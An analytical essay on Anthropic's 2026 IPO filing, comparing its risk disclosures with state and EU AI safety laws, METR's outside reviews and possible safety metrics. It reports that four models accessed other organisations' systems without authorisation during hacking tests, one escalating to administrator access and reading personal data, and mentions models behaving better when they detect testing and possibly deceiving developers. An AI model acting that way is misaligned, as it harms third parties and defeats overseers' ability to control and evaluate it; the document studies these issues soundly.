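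*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the filing also discloses past incidents in which four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests of their hacking skills. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more passwords, changed settings and opened somebody's personal information. Anthropic says it found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. These details are more useful than a general warning because somebody with access to the logs could check them.

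Anthropic warns that a catastrophe could be too large for any one insurer to cover, and perhaps too large for the whole industry. This is consistent with what insurers have said about their capacity.

Elsewhere the company mostly describes danger to the public as danger to its business. For example, it warns that its models might improve too quickly for adequate safety measures, which could lead to "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". The State of AI had predicted that the lawyers would present extinction as a risk of fines, lawsuits and bad publicity, because securities law is written as if the worst outcome were financial. Ervine had already found similar language in other companies' filings, where warnings about the ethics of AI ended with warnings about reputation.

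### How frank the filing is

Mills calls the filing unusually candid. It tells prospective shareholders that the company's products have broken into strangers' computers, an admission few companies make. The length of its risk factors is weak evidence of candour by comparison. They run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when that company first sold shares. But the risk factors for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, run to 50,400 words, and few people consider quantum computers a threat to humanity.

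A warning to investors can be true even if, as a sceptic might say, the company wrote it to protect itself. If a model causes a disaster, Anthropic's lawyers will be able to point to the page that warned of it. But Congress made companies liable so that fear of lawsuits would lead them to tell investors the truth, and this may have worked in the case of the four models.

Mowshowitz complains that existential risk appears only briefly in the filing, and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic treats misalignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks the company wants credit for its grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business, so it plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

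People at Anthropic have been much blunter elsewhere. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that a researcher resigned in September, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague then put the chance of extinction above 10 percent. A 10 percent chance that investors lose everything is plainly material under the usual test.

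Lawyers could still defend leaving out such a number. Amodei's estimate is a personal guess about AI in general, including models that Anthropic will never build, and the company would have trouble supporting it in court. Materiality also depends on what investors already know, and his estimate was public. A rule against misleading investors therefore probably allows a company to leave its chief executive's well-known estimate out of its prospectus.

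Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, argues in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026) that the prospectus covers the harm AI could do to Anthropic's shareholders but leaves out the harm it could do to everyone else. Anthropic even lists its own public statements about AI's dangers as a business risk, warning that they "may be used against us in litigation".

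Chakravorti compared the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he had assembled in a project with Oxfam. The prospectus mentioned overreliance on AI once and didn't mention the loss of workers' skills. He wants a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", which would amount to double materiality, meaning that a company discloses its effects on society as well as the risks to its own finances. The statement would have a basis in law, since Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and Delaware requires such companies to report periodically on how they have served the people their conduct affects. He says Anthropic's reports so far describe effort more than results.

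Chakravorti and Mowshowitz want different omissions corrected. Chakravorti's examples include a person in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud and a doctor in Poland whose skills declined. These are real harms, but a company could report all of them thoroughly without mentioning pandemics or loss of control.

### Why the share price settles little

On 18 November Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic 2026) reports that this valued the company at $1.5 trillion and that Anthropic increased the shares on offer from 825 million to 980 million. The banks then took up an option to buy another 147 million. Anthropic (2026) says it received about $91.6 billion from the offering, before fees, and another $26 billion from a separate sale to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and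 Nvidia.

Prices respond to new information, and the warning about human extinction was not new by October. Amodei and his staff had been talking about extinction in public, and Anthropic's concern about safety was a large part of its reputation. An investor who took the danger seriously would already have allowed for it, so the price doesn't show that investors were indifferent to the warning.

The price range doesn't show how investors reacted to the warning either. Anthropic set it after the October filing, so it already reflected any reaction. A final price of $83 instead of $78 shows only that demand was stronger than Anthropic and its banks had expected.

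Other factors could also have affected the price of Anthropic's shares. Its revenue for the first nine months of the year had risen to $33.2 billion, from $2.5 billion a year earlier. Ortutay writes that investors were nervous about an AI bubble, the removal of Nvidia's chief executive and the prospect of tougher laws from a Democratic Congress. If the warning had cut Anthropic's value by 5 percent while its growth added 20 percent, the shares would still have sold for more. Researchers can't separate the two effects because no very similar developer sold shares at the same time without the warning.

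Some of what worries safety researchers may attract shareholders. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if that fails. Faster research makes the company more valuable if all goes well, but leaves less time to check whether each new model is safe. Alarmed shareholders could sell, but they would have little chance of changing the plan by voting because the founders hold most of the control.

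Now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, researchers can run a better test. If the company reveals an unexpected safety problem, they can compare the fall in its share price with the change in other AI companies' share prices. The difference would show how much investors expect to lose from the problem, which could be far less than the damage to the public.

### Safety laws and company reports

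Several laws now make developers report on safety directly, without asking whether investors could lose money.

California's SB 53 took effect in 2026. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) calls it far weaker than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and notes that Anthropic endorsed SB 53. The law's main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. It covers catastrophic risks, which it defines by harm to the public: a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, through causes such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

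These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also summarise for the state the risks from models they use only internally, which a rule about products might miss. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar requirements but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It places its oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The legislature gave a financial regulator a role in AI safety by passing a safety law rather than by extending banking rules.

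The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed safety report on each model. The public may see only a summary of the report, or nothing.

| Source of the duty | Harm that counts | Who gets the information | Penalty |
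|---|---|---|---|
| US prospectus | Losses to investors | Everyone | Damages to buyers, up to what they paid |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic harm to the public | Everyone, but incident reports go to the state | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Catastrophic harm to the public | Everyone, but incident reports go to the state | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| EU code and AI Act | Large-scale harm to the public | Mainly the AI Office | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

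The American safety laws require developers to answer better questions than securities law does, but their penalties are tiny by comparison. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic took in enough revenue to cover a $1 million penalty about every 12 minutes. California will publish incident reports only in anonymous, combined form, which protects companies that report honestly but prevents outsiders from comparing developers. Comparison between rivals was the best-supported explanation for why publishing emissions led companies to cut them.

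Anthropic also publishes risk reports under its own safety policy. The headings alone of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contain more about loss of control than the prospectus does. The report presents the company's case as numbered claims that critics can challenge individually. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that any model covered by the report is severely and pervasively misaligned without anyone knowing. If one were, the company thinks it only "somewhat likely" that it could prevent catastrophic harm. An investor could learn from these claims how much the company's case depends on its being right that no model is misaligned in this way.

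### What outside checking added

One section of the August report dealt with a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company can reach it by doubling the pace at which its models improve, as long as AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. If models would gain 10 points a year on some scale without AI's help, a gain of 20 would reach the threshold, and 13 would fall well short.

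In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Readers couldn't tell whether that meant 1.3 or 1.9. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that a private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". The research organisation METR read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

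The disagreement was limited. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, and found it only plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. Anthropic's public statement was not false, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader who relied on it would have got the wrong impression, and only someone with access to the private figures could have known that.

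METR also looked at more recent data and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The public can't check this very well either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good safety reason for secrecy, but the secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead.

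Meanwhile, Anthropic kept revising its prospectus. Zinner compared three versions:

- On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. It said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.
- On 2 November it added that it had in fact failed to notice one in time before, and said it might "imminently" meet the threshold.
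- On 10 November, eight days before it priced the shares, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress and not on what it had observed from current ones.

METR published its findings on 5 November, between the second and third versions. The findings may have influenced the change, but the second version shows that Anthropic was already moving toward it. The rule against describing past events as mere possibilities would also explain why the company admitted that it had earlier failed to notice an acceleration.

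Zinner found no separate announcement of the November decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, which is a point in favour of securities law. The public would probably have heard eventually, because Anthropic had said it would soon publish more about the acceleration, but the share sale gave the company a strong reason to disclose the decision in writing by a fixed date.

The disclosure still leaves out which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, and when. Anthropic's policy does set out what it plans to do at the threshold, including recording its critical development work and using AI to monitor staff and models for suspicious behaviour. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Nothing in the filing shows that telling investors about the threshold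 made the company slow down.

Outside reviewers of AI models are much less independent than accountants. An accountant who audits the figures in a prospectus signs the audit report, the company can't rewrite it, and investors can sue the accountant if it is wrong. In September, METR (2026) summarised its evaluation of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. METR had relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten working days of access to the model for its own tests.

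In October Anthropic also had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, though it removed nothing. The terms were better by November, but Anthropic still decided what evidence the public could see. It could remove only information that wasn't already public, and METR could tell readers when Anthropic had removed something and whether that affected the conclusions.

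### Looking for an equivalent of tonnes

Developers could publish several figures about safety, but none is as easy to check and compare as a factory's carbon emissions.

Safety incidents are the most obvious candidate, because developers already have to report some of them. But the number reported depends on how closely a developer looks for them. Suppose one developer has 50 incidents in a year, monitors all its models' work and catches 40 of them. Its rival has 100 incidents, monitors a tenth of the work and catches 10. The rival has twice as many incidents but reports a quarter as many. Developers could publish the share of work they monitor alongside the count, and an outsider could search a random sample of logs for incidents the developers missed. Those checks would help a lot, but a company could still argue over what counts as an incident.

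Test results are easier to compare if the same people test every developer's models. But tests can't rule out rare behaviour. If a model passes all 3,000 of a set of independent tests, we can be 95 percent confident only that it fails less than about once in 1,000 attempts. A model that carries out 10 million tasks a day could still fail nearly 10,000 times a day.

Tests of ability have the opposite problem, because a model can be too capable for them to measure. METR (2026) tested an earlier model, Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's ability. Developers can also train a model on material that resembles the test. Worse, the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere, a limitation Anthropic lists in its August report.

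Accountants could audit what a developer spends on safety, but that figure wouldn't measure how much safer the spending made its models. A company that fixed a serious weakness for $10 million would look worse than one that wasted $100 million on the same problem. Developers would also have a lot of freedom in deciding what to count. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably improves the product and perhaps makes it safer, so a developer that spent $2 billion on this could count all of that money as safety spending or none.

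METR's factor of 1.97 is less precise than it looks because it depends on an estimate of how fast models would have improved without AI's help, which nobody can observe. If a developer's models gain 20 points in a year, the developer can report a factor of 2 by assuming that they would have gained 10 without that help, or 1.8 by assuming 11.

The most promising measure may be how long a team of hired experts needs to defeat a developer's defences. In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that its experts took about ten minutes to find a general way round the safeguards meant to stop one model from helping with biological weapons, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. The figure is easy to understand, rivals can compare it, and a developer usually has to improve its safeguards to raise it. A similar test could measure how long a team takes to steal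 a model.

A developer could game this measure too by learning one team's methods and blocking only those, so the testers would have to change their methods and members regularly. The measure also covers only what people do to a model or with it, so a model could resist outside attackers for a month and still be deceiving its own developer.
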